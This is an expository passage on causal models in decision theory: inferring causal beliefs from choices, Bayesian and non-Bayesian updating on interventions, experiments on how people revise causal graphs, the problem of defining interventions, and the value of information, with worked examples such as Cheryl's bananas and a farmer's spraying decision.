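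By Schenone's definition, X causes Y if intervening on X can change which bets on Y the decision-maker prefers, even with every other variable held fixed by intervention. Three axioms then connect causes with beliefs:

- No variable is a direct or indirect cause of itself.
- Information about a variable's remaining causes is always useful for predicting it, whichever of its other causes the decision-maker has already observed or set.
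- If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent given their causes.

Schenone also assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility, that no common causes are missing, and that every combination of values has positive probability. Under these assumptions, the axioms hold if and only if some acyclic graph represents the preferences, and that graph is unique. A fourth axiom ensures that the probabilities after an intervention match those given by Pearl's method. The axioms are norms for a statistical model used in research, and Schenone does not claim that people obey them.

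Bets avoid the problem of ties. Cheryl may dislike headaches and stomach aches equally, but if she believes that a pill causes headaches, she will still prefer a bet that pays a dollar if she gets a headache to one that pays a dollar if she gets a stomach ache. But bets can miss effects that Halpern and Piermont's conditional actions could reveal. The tablet described earlier reverses whether she gets a migraine on days when a fair coin would otherwise decide. Her probability of a migraine is one half with or without it, so if the only variables are the tablet and the migraine, Schenone's definition implies that the tablet does not cause migraines. Conditional actions could reveal the tablet's effect because they can depend on the coin. Adding the coin to Schenone's model would violate its assumption that every combination of values is possible.

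Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, keep the available actions ordinary and vary the data that the decision-maker sees. In their example, a doctor can prescribe a drug that reduces amyloid plaque in the brain. She has data on 80 patients, some of whom also have tangles, another sign of Alzheimer's disease:

| | Healthy among patients with plaque | Healthy among patients without plaque |
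|---|---|---|
| No tangles | 7 of 10 | 18 of 30 |
| Tangles | 9 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
| Everyone | 16 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

A doctor who believes that plaque causes tangles compares the totals. She expects 50% of patients to be healthy without plaque and 40% with it, so she prescribes the drug. A doctor who believes that tangles come first and affect both plaque and health compares patients within each row and then averages the rows. She expects 40% to be healthy without plaque and 50% with it, so she doesn't prescribe it. An analyst who sees whether a doctor prescribes the drug based on this dataset can tell which of the two causal graphs she is using.

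Ellis and Thysen prove that choices across many datasets reveal the shortest causal chains from the action to the outcome, and the confounders that the person adjusts for. The choices do not reveal longer chains that contain a shorter one, because these make no difference to the person's predictions. The result requires that whenever two variables directly cause a third, one of the two also directly causes the other. The analyst does not need to know in advance which variable the person cares about. According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a single dataset can be enough if the analyst knows the utility function and the choice frequencies follow the standard logit formula. The review adds that people usually control only a few of the variables that affect their utility. This makes it harder to identify their causal beliefs, because the analyst sees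 only choices between the available actions, not preferences over arbitrary interventions.

Alexander and Gilboa understand a causal relationship as one that reduces Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce the data. According to Ellis and Thysen, Alexander and Gilboa do not explicitly relate this idea to choice, so it gives an analyst no method for inferring causal beliefs from behaviour.

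### What good performance reveals

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), start from an agent's competence instead of its preferences. They assume that the agent continues to choose well under interventions on the environment's variables and random mixtures of such interventions. They prove that, for almost all environments that meet their assumptions, the agent's choices under these interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences utility.

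Suppose, for example, that an agent gets 1 for carrying an umbrella when it rains or leaving it at home when it is dry, and 0 otherwise. We make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the usual probability of rain is r, the new probability is q + (1 − q)r, and carrying the umbrella becomes the best choice when this passes one half. An agent that switches at q = 0.375 is therefore acting as if r = 0.2. By changing other variables as well, we can find out how the probability of rain depends on its causes.

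Richens and Everitt allow the agent to be imperfect and measure its regret, which is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If regret is small after every change, we can recover an approximate causal model, and for small regret the error grows in proportion to it. The person analysing the choices must know the utility function, and the best decision must depend on the environment. The decision also must not affect the other variables that influence utility. Carrying an umbrella meets this last condition because it doesn't change the weather. Cheryl's banana violates it in the model where bananas cause the shortage that gives her migraines, so the theorem doesn't cover many of the actions that Halpern and colleagues want to describe.

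The theorem also differs from Halpern and Piermont's because it recovers approximately how the environment works, not just what the agent believes about it. An agent with low regret after every relevant change cannot be badly wrong about the causes that matter to its utility. Halpern and Piermont's theorem allows false beliefs, so a causally sophisticated person's preferences may reveal that she believes in a lucky charm.

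*General Agents Need World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) extends the approach to actions that change the environment. It covers agents that fully observe the state of their environment and can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals. We can use such an agent's choices to estimate the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The estimates become more accurate as the agent succeeds at longer sequences of goals. An agent that pursues only goals it can achieve in one step need not have learned these probabilities.

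## What the result of an action teaches about the causal model

Preferences can at best reveal what a person believes at one moment. Her beliefs then change as she acts and sees the results, and how they change depends on what she was unsure about.

Halpern and colleagues distinguish Cheryl's uncertainty about the true model from her uncertainty about the context. The model stays the same in every period, while the context changes. She needs to know the distribution π only for the exogenous variables that appear in the models she considers possible. Experience can remove her uncertainty about the model, but not about the next context. If she knew the true model, she would know how often a forced banana leads to a migraine, but she still couldn't say whether tomorrow's would.

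Halpern and colleagues say they could easily let the agent be unsure about π too, and that they leave this out to keep the theory simple. Assuming that the agent knows π makes learning easier. If Cheryl did not know how common potassium shortages were, a week of migraines could mean that bananas were harmful, or just that shortages were more frequent than she had thought.

### Updating on an intervention

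Suppose the agent makes an observation o = ⟨X←x, Y = y⟩. The likelihood of o under a model M is the total probability of the contexts in which M would have produced it:

π(M, o) = π({u : Y = y in M after X←x, in context u})

The agent then applies Bayes' rule to her current belief μ. Her new probability for M is

μᵒ(M) = μ(M) π(M, o) / Σ_M′ μ(M′) π(M′, o)

This differs from an ordinary statistical update only in that the likelihood comes from the model *after* the intervention. For example, let U be a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1. In model M1, A = U and B = A, so A copies the coin and B copies A. In model M2, B = U and A = B, so B copies the coin and A copies B. The agent initially assigns equal probability to M1 and M2.

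| What the agent does and sees | Likelihood under M1 | Likelihood under M2 | New probability of M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets nothing, sees A = B = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sets A to 1, sees B = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Sets A to 1, sees B = 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

She can't tell the models apart by watching, because A and B always match in both. But when she sets A to 1, B is always 1 in M1, while in M2 it still depends on the coin and is 1 only half the time. If she then saw B = 1 but forgot that she had set A, she would wrongly leave her odds unchanged.

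A single B = 0 rules out M1, but B = 1 only makes M1 more likely. After n periods in which she sets A to 1 and sees B = 1, the probability of M1 is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1), which is above 0.999 after ten periods but never reaches 1. She can't expect the experiment to raise her probability for M1 on average. Her probability of seeing B = 1 is 3/4, so her average probability for M1 afterwards is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2, the same as before.

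Cheryl's two models are harder to separate, because a migraine may or may not follow a forced banana in either of them. If she starts with even odds, a morning without a migraine raises the probability of the original model, in which bananas are harmless, to about 0.68, and a morning with one lowers it to about 0.28. Repeating the action can separate them. If she eats 20 forced bananas and gets 13 migraines, that record is nearly 800 times as probable in the rival model as in the original one, so her probability for the original model falls from 0.5 to about 0.001. The order of the good and bad mornings doesn't matter, because the likelihoods are multiplied.

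### Evidence that no believed model can explain

Bayes' rule is undefined when every model the agent believes possible gives her observation a likelihood of zero. For example, if she is certain of M1, sets A to 1 and sees B = 0, the formula gives 0/0. Halpern and colleagues call such evidence inexplicable. To describe how she updates her beliefs in this case, they give her a conditional probability system, an idea they trace to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s.

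A conditional probability system over a set of models E contains a separate probability distribution μ_F for every non-empty subset F of E. The distribution μ_F describes what the agent believes when the evidence has narrowed the possibilities to F. Her current beliefs are μ_E. The distributions must satisfy two conditions for all F″ ⊆ F′ ⊆ F:

- **CP1:** μ_F(F) = 1
- **CP2:** μ_F(F″) = μ_F′(F″) × μ_F(F′)

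Under CP1, the agent treats the evidence as fact. CP2 is the usual rule for conditional probability, written as a product to avoid dividing by zero. For example, if she gives M1 a probability of 0.3 and M1 and M2 a combined probability of 0.6, then when she learns that one of the two is true, she must raise M1 to 0.5. But if μ_F(F′) is zero, both sides of CP2 are zero whatever μ_F′ is. So when she learns something she had given zero probability, CP2 doesn't determine her new beliefs from her old ones, and the system has to specify the new ones separately.

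To illustrate the whole procedure, we add a model M3, where A = U and B = 1 − A. An agent who is certain of M1 sets A to 1 and sees B = 0. Only M2 and M3 could have produced this result. Suppose her distribution for the set {M2, M3} gives 0.8 to M2 and 0.2 to M3. She multiplies these by the likelihoods, which are 1/2 for M2 and 1 for M3. The products are 0.4 and 0.2, so her new probabilities are 2/3 for M2 and 1/3 for M3.

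When she abandons M1, she keeps what she learned from earlier observations, because each observation updates every distribution in the system, including those she is not using. If she had once watched A and B without interfering and seen that both were 1, she would already have removed M3, and the surprise would then have made her certain of M2. If the system includes the true model, at least one model always remains, because what actually happens is always possible under the true model.

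Halpern and colleagues add that these distributions for surprises are the analyst's description of how the agent will behave. She does not consciously hold them and need not anticipate how she would react. Two agents with the same current beliefs will therefore make the same choices until something inexplicable happens, even if they would react to it in opposite ways. This seems psychologically realistic, but it means we can't predict an agent's response to a surprise from her earlier choices. The two conditions don't help much, since they allow almost any response. In their examples of the colonial governor's cobra bounty and of a tribe whose members think their prayers make the sun rise, Halpern and colleagues stipulate that a surprised agent would adopt the true model.

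Evidence is inexplicable only if its probability is exactly zero, a condition that is hard to meet when contexts are random. Suppose Cheryl had been certain of the original model before her 20 bananas. Thirteen migraines are very unlikely in that model but still possible, so Bayes' rule applies and leaves her certain, as it would even after a thousand bananas.

Halpern and colleagues list four special cases of their framework:

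- There is only one possible context. Each action then has a single result in each model, so an observation either eliminates a model or leaves it as likely as before relative to the other survivors. If the coin always landed on 1, for instance, an agent could tell M1 from M2 at once by setting A to 0.
- The agent is certain of a single model after any body of evidence, although it may be a different model each time.
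- The agent gives every acyclic model some probability from the start. Nothing can then surprise her, and she needs only Bayes' rule.
- After any body of evidence, the agent is certain of one causal graph but considers every set of equations with that graph possible. She learns about the equations in the ordinary way, and reconsiders the graph only when none of them could have produced what she saw.

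An agent who considers every model is the easiest to describe mathematically, but Cheryl would then have to track billions of candidate equations for bananas alone.

### How people revise their causal beliefs

Halpern and colleagues suggest that real people resemble the agent who is certain of one model at a time. As evidence, they cite Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016), who argue in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* that people keep a single causal graph in mind and change it a piece at a time. The title refers to Otto Neurath's comparison of theorists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one beam while the others keep them afloat.

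Bramley and colleagues analysed data from 370 people: 139 from an earlier study, 120 they recruited online and 111 undergraduates. Each participant saw three or four grey circles on a screen and had to work out which ones activated which others. In each test, participants fixed some circles on or off, left the rest free, and saw which of the free ones lit up. They then drew arrows to show their best guess at the connections. There are 25 possible acyclic graphs for three circles and 543 for four.

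In the online experiment, a cause activated its effect 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and circles with no active cause lit up by chance 10% or 25% of the time. Participants had six tests for each set of three circles and eight for each set of four. The researchers erased the drawing after every test so that participants could not appear to hold a steady belief just by leaving the old arrows in place. They paid for accuracy at randomly chosen points to encourage honest guesses throughout.

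Participants identified slightly more than half of the connections correctly, where guessing would have given a third. This was worse than an ideal Bayesian would have done with the same data. Their graphs also changed less between tests than those of a simulated learner who drew a fresh graph from the Bayesian posterior each time:

| Average number of connections changed after a test | Three circles | Four circles |
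|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.92 | 1.69 |
| Fresh draw from the Bayesian posterior | 1.47 | 2.94 |
| Random graph | 1.99 | 3.96 |

This comparison slightly exaggerates people's stubbornness, since a Bayesian who always reported the most probable graph would also change her answer less often than one who sampled one at random. But inattentive participants probably raised the average number of changes, which makes people look less stubborn. With three circles, participants who scored clearly above chance changed only 0.85 connections, compared with 1.3 for everyone else.

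The undergraduates also had to predict the result of each test before seeing it. Their predictions matched the graph they had last drawn more closely than a probability-weighted average over all the graphs. Bramley and colleagues note that these measurements were noisy and the effects small.

They then compared several rules that might explain the sequences of drawings:

- Under the Neurath's ship rule, a learner reconsiders one connection at a time while holding the others fixed, and usually stops after a step or two. She uses only the evidence she has gathered since she last changed her graph.
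- Under simple endorsement, she draws an arrow from any circle she switched on to every circle that lit up, and removes its arrows to those that did not.
- Under win-stay, lose-sample, she tends to keep her graph if it made the latest result likely, and otherwise draws a new one from the Bayesian posterior.

Neurath's ship had the best overall fit. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it scored 93,381, compared with 94,326 for simple endorsement and 97,643 for win-stay, lose-sample. But win-stay, lose-sample best described 102 individuals, against 85 for Neurath's ship and 80 for simple endorsement. A rule that makes small random changes without regard to the evidence best described another 70, and an exact Bayesian model best described fewer than 30. When Bramley and colleagues simulated 139 learners who followed Neurath's ship, the fitting method misclassified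 72 of them as making random changes.

All three leading rules keep one graph at a time, so the experiments support that idea better than they support any particular way of revising the graph. The results don't fully fit Halpern and colleagues' special case. Because of the noise, every pattern of lights was possible under every graph, so an agent who was certain of one model at a time would have drawn the same graph after every test. The participants, however, gave up graphs that had only become implausible. Bramley and colleagues suggest adding a threshold to their account, so that a learner starts again when her predictions become bad enough. Halpern and colleagues' agent would need something similar.

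The task also asked for only one graph, and participants could have named their best guess while taking others seriously. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* describes two studies in which people seemed to consider several structures at once. In an experiment by Gershman, participants learned how a cue and its context affected an outcome. If the context had made no difference, they expected the cue to work in new contexts too, but if the cue and context had mattered together, they were reluctant to generalise. Acuña and Schrater studied choices between options whose rewards might or might not be linked. When the evidence about the link was ambiguous, people's behaviour fell between what would suit linked rewards and what would suit unlinked ones, and it shifted smoothly as the evidence changed. A learner who weighs several causal structures would behave this way,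 although neither study measured beliefs about the structures directly.

Another experiment in the review may explain why the findings differ. Musolff and Zimmermann told participants that one of two models determined an outcome. When participants had to calculate each model's results instead of being given them, they used only the more likely model, even though they acknowledged that the other might be true. People may therefore hold several models in mind but act on one because combining them is too much work.

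People also make errors that a Bayesian learner would not. According to *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, they tend to judge each causal link separately, so their conclusions depend on the order of the evidence and they draw too many arrows. For example, if X activates Y and Y activates Z, switching on X activates both Y and Z, and many people conclude that X also affects Z directly.

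People can also protect a belief by adding assumptions to it. The economics and psychology review describes data in which 80% of patients recovered whether or not they took a medicine. People typically conclude from such data that the medicine works. In a study by Ng and colleagues, participants spontaneously assumed that the untreated patients had stronger immunity or milder illness, which would explain why they recovered as often as the treated patients.

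### Knowing which intervention took place

The same kind of defence can protect a causal model from being refuted by an experiment. Halpern and colleagues' update assumes that the agent's record of what she set is correct. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) ask what justifies saying that a real action was a particular intervention.

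The first example is an imaginary conversation between Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which both have a mean of 0. A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure that they have no hidden common cause, but he doesn't know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution.

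On Omar's first attempt, B still varies, so Sofia reasonably replies that he has not set B to 5. On his second attempt, B is always 5 but A is always 1. Sofia objects that he has also set A and tells him not to change A's distribution. On his third attempt, B is always 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia declares she was right.

If B caused A, setting B to 5 would have given A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. But Sofia's instructions required Omar to reject any attempt that changed A's distribution, so he could never have reported that result. Her prediction can be read in two ways, and neither tests whether A causes B. If it means that anything that makes B equal 5 will leave A unchanged, Omar's second attempt refutes it, even if A causes B. If it covers only actions that make B equal 5 *without affecting A*, it is true whether A causes B or B causes A.

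Jørgensen and colleagues study the problem in general by separating real actions from interventions in the model. An interpretation is a rule that determines which interventions, if any, a real action counts as. A model is valid under an interpretation if its predictions are correct whenever an action counts as one of its interventions. Their models use a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes, instead of structural equations. An intervention can give a variable a fixed value or a new distribution. They think the same points apply to structural equations.

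They propose four conditions that a good interpretation should meet:

- **D1:** If an act produces the distribution that the model gives for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2:** An act does not count as two interventions for which the model gives different distributions.
- **D3:** Whether an act counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
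- **D4:** An act that creates dependencies the causal graph does not allow does not count as any intervention.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that only a circular interpretation can satisfy all four, at least for acts that change the distribution of the variables. Under the circular interpretation, an act counts as an intervention exactly when it produces the distribution that the model gives for that intervention. We can see why in four steps:

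1. Suppose an act counts as an intervention d. By D4, its results contain only dependencies that the graph allows.
2. The model must then include some intervention e that gives exactly those results, even if e has to change every variable at once.
3. By D1, the act also counts as e. By D3, it still counts as d when we take e into consideration.
4. By D2, the model must give the same distribution for d and e. The prediction for d is therefore correct.

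It follows that no experiment can refute a model that fits the data from passive observation, because whenever a prediction fails, the act was not the intervention that the prediction was about. In the coin example, an agent who sets A to 1 and sees B = 0 should reject M1. But a defender of M1 could reply that the agent must also have set B to 0. Her record would then describe an intervention on both variables, whose result has probability 1 in both models, so she would learn nothing.

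To escape the circle, we have to give up at least one condition. One option is to drop D2 and count an act as an intervention on a variable if it changes that variable's distribution given its direct causes. The act may change other things too, as long as it satisfies D4. Sofia's experiment is then a real test. Omar's third attempt counts as setting B to 5, and it refutes the model in which B causes A, because A's mean stayed at 0 instead of rising to 2.5.

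Another benefit is that the result of an action can refute a causal model, as Jørgensen and colleagues' example about cholesterol shows with invented numbers. Suppose that each extra unit of LDL cholesterol raises a heart disease score by 2, while each extra unit of HDL cholesterol lowers it by 1. Suppose also that in observational data, the score rises by half a point on average for each extra unit of total cholesterol. A researcher who measures only the total might conclude that raising it by one unit would raise the score by half a point. But raising LDL by one unit also raises the total by one unit, and the score then rises by 2, which refutes the researcher's model. This seems right, since the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind one raises.

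The drawback is that clumsy experiments can refute correct models. Omar's second attempt counts as setting B to 5, even though it also set A to 1. It therefore refutes the model in which A causes B, and that model may well be true. A correct model is safe from refutation only if nobody performs an act that changes several variables at once, which is hard to guarantee.

Jørgensen and colleagues also suggest counting only the simplest act that would otherwise qualify as an intervention. Suppose researchers pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week to study the effect on their hearts, and the participants start exercising to compensate. Smoking while taking up exercise is not the simplest way to smoke a pack of cigarettes, so their behaviour would not count as an intervention on smoking. Requiring everything except smoking to stay the same would not work, because smokers will inevitably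 take smoking breaks and carry lighters, and the researchers want to see whether heart health changes.

This interpretation violates both D1 and D2, and it requires a measure of simplicity from outside the causal model. The choice of measure can decide whether the model is valid. In one example, a person can stand in any of three positions on the left or three on the right. On the left, the two outer positions give a reward of 1 and the middle one gives a reward of −1. Someone who usually picks a position at random will earn the reward of 1 on two thirds of her visits to the left, and a simple model predicts the same for anyone who is made to go left. The prediction is correct if the simplest act is the least specific one, which is to go left and pick a position at random. If the simplest act is instead the one that takes the fewest steps, the person walks to the middle position and always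 loses 1, so the prediction is wrong.

In practice, scientists avoid many of these disputes because they share unstated conventions about what an experiment should involve. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that such conventions always exist. They worry particularly about research in which a language model proposes an experiment, a human carries it out, and the language model judges whether the result refutes a causal model. The human and the language model may understand "intervene on B alone" differently.

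Halpern and colleagues' agent avoids the circle because her set of available actions specifies which intervention each one performs before she sees any results. If she sets A to 1 and sees B = 0, she can't keep M1 by deciding afterwards that her action was a different intervention. But the specification may be wrong, and then she will draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate observation.

The modeller can allow for some of these mistakes by using a variable for what the agent tries to do, as with Cheryl's attempt to eat a banana. Suppose that an attempt to set A to 1 always succeeds, but has a 10% chance of also knocking B to 0. After an attempt, the probability that B = 0 is 0.1 in M1 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 in M2. If the agent starts with even odds and sees B = 0, her probability for M1 falls to about 0.15 instead of zero. Seeing B = 1 still raises it to 2/3. However, she needs to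 know how often such accidents happen, and still has to be right about what she attempted.

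## The value of what an intervention teaches

An agent who can work out how each possible result would change her beliefs can choose an action partly for what she expects to learn from it. She may even choose one that she expects to leave her worse off at first, if the result is likely enough to improve her later choices.

Suppose a pest destroys a farmer's crop every year unless something stops it. Spraying (S←1) costs 4, and a saved crop is worth 10. Let C be 1 if the crop survives and 0 otherwise, so that UTIL = 10C − 4S. The farmer considers two models possible. In M1, spraying saves the crop, so C = S. In M2, spraying has no effect, so C = 0. Only one context is possible, and she gives M1 a probability of 0.3.

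Spraying has a utility of 6 in M1 and −4 in M2, so its one-shot utility is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1. Not spraying has a utility of 0 in both models. If this is her last harvest, she should not spray. But if she will face the same pest every year, spraying once will show her which model is true, and if it is M1, she can gain 6 in every later year.

### Adding the future to one-shot utility

Halpern and colleagues define the value of an action a, given beliefs μ, as

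VAL(a, μ) = Σ_M Σ_u [UTIL(M^a, u) + δ max_a′ VAL(a′, μ^a_M,u)] π(u) μ(M)

The first term in the brackets is the agent's utility in the current period, and its average over models and contexts is the one-shot utility of a. In the second term, μ^a_M,u is her beliefs after she takes a and sees its result in model M and context u. The maximum is the best value she can achieve from the next period onwards, starting with those beliefs. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one, so a utility of 1 three periods from now counts as δ³.

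Many pairs of a model and a context give the same observation. If we group them, the formula becomes

VAL(a, μ) = UTIL(a, μ) + δ Σ_o P(o) V(μᵒ)

where P(o) is the probability she gives to observing o after taking a, and V(μᵒ) is the highest VAL available once she has updated on o.

After the farmer sprays, she knows which model is true. In M1 she will spray every year, which is worth 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + …, or 6/(1 − δ). In M2 she will never spray again, which is worth 0. The value of spraying this year is therefore

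−1 + δ × 0.3 × 6/(1 − δ) = 1.8/(1 − δ) − 2.8

This is positive if δ is above 5/14, or about 0.36, and equals 15.2 at δ = 0.9. She learns nothing by not spraying, because the crop dies in both models, so waiting only postpones the experiment. Waiting a year and then spraying is worth 0.9 × 15.2 = 13.68, so she should spray now.

Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on the probability p of M1. Spraying this year is worth 10p − 4 + 6pδ/(1 − δ), which is positive when p is above 4(1 − δ)/(10 − 4δ). If this were the only year, p would have to be above 0.4. At δ = 0.9, the farmer should spray if p is above 0.0625, because she risks losing 4 once but might gain 6 every year. When p is between 0.0625 and 0.4, spraying is exploration, an action that is worthwhile only because of the information it provides. The alternative is exploitation, taking the action with the highest one-shot utility.

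VAL appears on both sides of its own definition, so we have to check that the equation has exactly one solution. UTIL has finitely many possible values, so discounting keeps the total finite. If two guesses at VAL differ by at most d, putting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most δd. Repeating this step shrinks the difference towards zero, so only one bounded function can satisfy the equation, and any starting guess leads to it. This argument requires δ to be less than 1. With δ = 1, the farmer's expected total would be infinite whether she sprayed this year or next, so she could not compare the two.

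The agent does not plan for evidence she could not explain, because the sum gives weight only to results she thinks possible. Including such evidence would require a separate term.

### Planning over beliefs

Computer scientists would call this a partially observable decision process, in which an agent acts over many periods without seeing everything that affects the results. According to *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024), a common way to solve such problems is to transform them into problems where the agent's decisions depend on her current beliefs about the hidden part. VAL is a Bellman recursion of this kind, with beliefs in place of physical states.

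Halpern and colleagues' agent must learn about the true causal model, which is hidden from her and never changes. (Researchers call a problem Bayes-adaptive when the unknown is the law that governs the results.) Each period also has a fresh context, so only her beliefs carry over from one period to the next. For example, the farmer's spray cannot build up in the soil unless one extends the framework.

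Such problems can be very hard to solve exactly. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a finite number of periods with partial observation is, in general, PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

A fixed hidden model makes the calculation easier. Suppose Cheryl either eats or refuses a banana each morning and then sees whether she gets a migraine. Each day has four possible records, so 20 days have 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible histories. But her beliefs depend only on the total for each kind of record, and only 1,771 combinations of totals are possible. She can also stop the calculation at day 89 if UTIL = B − 10H and δ = 0.9, because everything after that changes the answer by less than 0.01. By then there are still only about 126,000 combinations.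 The calculation becomes hard again when she observes many variables or considers many models. An action that reveals ten yes-or-no variables has up to 1,024 possible results.

The agent might try to avoid the causal models and just record how well each action has worked. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent who learns from her own actions can treat the conditional probabilities in her records as causal effects. They give the example of an athlete whose injury affects both whether she shoots and whether she scores. A coach who doesn't know about the injury may misjudge the effect of shooting, but the athlete knows about it and can take it into account. Like the tickle defence, this argument assumes that an agent is aware of the causes of her own actions. Halpern and colleagues' agent doesn't need this self-knowledge, because her interventions override those causes.

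A simple record of results would eventually show Cheryl how each action performs, but it would not let her learn about one action from the results of another. In her two models, a migraine after refusing a banana is evidence that bananas are harmless, and it is exactly as strong as the evidence from a morning without a migraine after eating one. If she kept separate records for the two actions, she would have to eat bananas to find out what they do.

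### Information value as a difference

Calculating the value of information became standard in decision analysis in the 1960s. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer calculated the value of sample data in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard gave a general treatment in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of information is the utility an agent can expect if she learns it before acting, minus the utility she can expect if she acts without it.

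Suppose the farmer has only one harvest left, and somebody offers to tell her which model is true before she decides. She would then spray only in M1, which is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. Without the information she would not spray, which is worth 0. She should therefore pay up to 1.8 for it.

With many harvests, the value of observation depends on which alternative we compare against. At δ = 0.9, spraying this year and seeing the result is worth 15.2. The table gives the value of four alternatives, with the resulting value of observation in brackets.

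| Results she cannot see | She sprays this year anyway | She does the best she can |
|---|---|---|
| Every year's | −1 (16.2) | 0 (15.2) |
| Only this year's | 12.68 (2.52) | 13.68 (1.52) |

If she sprays and never sees a result, she loses 1 on average and then gives up spraying, so observation is worth 15.2 − (−1) = 16.2. If she misses only this year's result, she can repeat the experiment next year. Spraying this year is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 15.2 = 12.68, and observation is worth only 2.52. The right-hand column is lower because a farmer who knows that she won't see the result can save her money by not spraying. In all four cases, hiding the result would also require hiding her utility, since she could infer from a utility of 6 or −4 whether the crop had survived.

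*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that information has no value if and only if an action that was optimal beforehand is certain to remain optimal afterwards, so beliefs may change a great deal without affecting any choice.

For example, Cheryl prefers to eat a banana only if the original model, where bananas are harmless, has a probability above about 0.81. Suppose she starts with even odds and eats one as an experiment. A morning without a migraine raises the probability to 0.68, and a migraine lowers it. She will refuse the next banana in either case, so the result has no value for that choice. But two mornings without a migraine would raise the probability to 0.82, and she would then eat a third banana. Two observations can therefore be valuable together even if neither is valuable by itself. An agent who looked only one day ahead would miss this value,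 but VAL includes it because it covers all later choices.

### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information is never worth less than nothing. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should bother to gather new evidence. Let W(a, μ) be the expected utility of an act a given beliefs μ. The proof has four steps:

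1. Before the agent makes an observation, her expected probability for each model afterwards equals her current probability: Σ_o P(o) μᵒ(M) = μ(M). This follows from Bayes' rule.
2. W is an average over models, so the first step implies that Σ_o P(o) W(a, μᵒ) = W(a, μ) for any fixed act a. Planning to do a whatever she observes is worth exactly as much as doing a now.
3. After observing o, she can choose the act that is best given μᵒ, which is at least as good as a.
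4. Averaging over observations gives Σ_o P(o) max_a′ W(a′, μᵒ) ≥ W(a, μ). This holds for every a, including the one that is best without the information.

*Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) gives essentially the same proof for an organism, with reproductive value in place of utility. The proof also applies to VAL if we let a stand for a complete plan for all later periods. So if two available actions make the same intervention but one reveals more variables, that one has at least as high a VAL.

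The word "free" matters because a test such as Cheryl's blood test may cost more than its result is worth. Other assumptions are less obvious.

The expectation uses the agent's own probabilities. Suppose Cheryl gives the original model a probability of 0.85 and eats a banana. If she gets a migraine, the probability falls to 0.69 and she refuses the next banana. If the original model is true, refusing is a mistake that loses her 1, and it happens 26% of the time, so watching for migraines loses her 0.26 on average. If the rival model is true, watching gains her about 2.83 on average. By her own probabilities, the expected gain is 0.15 × 2.83 − 0.85 × 0.26, or about 0.20. A friend who knew that bananas were harmless could still reasonably want her to ignore the result.

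Free information can also harm an agent if other people react to the agent having it. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 8 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth 0 to the seller and 2 to the buyer. If neither knows which it is, the car is worth 4 on average to the seller and 6 to the buyer, and they can trade at 5. Now suppose the seller finds out, and the buyer knows this. The seller would keep a good car unless the price were at least 8, but the buyer will not pay 8 for a car worth 6 on average. The car therefore sells only if it is bad, say at a price of 1. The seller ends up with 8 or 1, an average of 4.5, which is less than the 5 she would have received without the information. Deciding to ignore what she knows would not help her, because the buyer has no reason to believe that she will.

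*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) shows that some small change to a game will increase the amount of information and lower a player's payoff, unless the changes that most increase the payoff are also those that most increase the information. Such a change may alter more than what the player knows, so this phenomenon is broader than the seller's problem.

In Halpern and colleagues' framework, the observed set Y does not appear in any equation, so nobody can react to whether the agent is observing. The framework also excludes people who would prefer not to know. A patient may refuse a test for an incurable disease because knowing would make her miserable, but UTIL depends on the values of variables, not on beliefs. To represent her, the modeller would have to add a variable for being told the result.

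Finally, the proof requires the agent to maximise expected utility with a single probability distribution. Peter Wakker showed that people who violate the independence axiom (the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition on mixing prospects) may be averse to information. People with imprecise probabilities may be too. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs 0.4 and pays 1 for heads, so it is worth 0.1. An unrelated event E could have any probability from 0 to 1, and a cautious agent judges bets by their lowest expected value. She then learns whether the coin and E "match" (heads and E happened, or tails and E didn't). If they match, the probability of heads equals the unknown probability of E. If they don't, it equals 1 minus that probability. Either way, the probability of heads could now be anything from 0 to 1, so she refuses a bet that she would have accepted without the information.

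Philosophers and statisticians call this spreading of probabilities dilation. The agent can avoid the loss by choosing a complete plan before she gets the information and sticking to it. As *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains, a plan to do the same thing whatever she learns keeps its guaranteed value. Here "accept in either case" is still worth 0.1, so information cannot make the best plan worse.

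### An agent who is certain of one model

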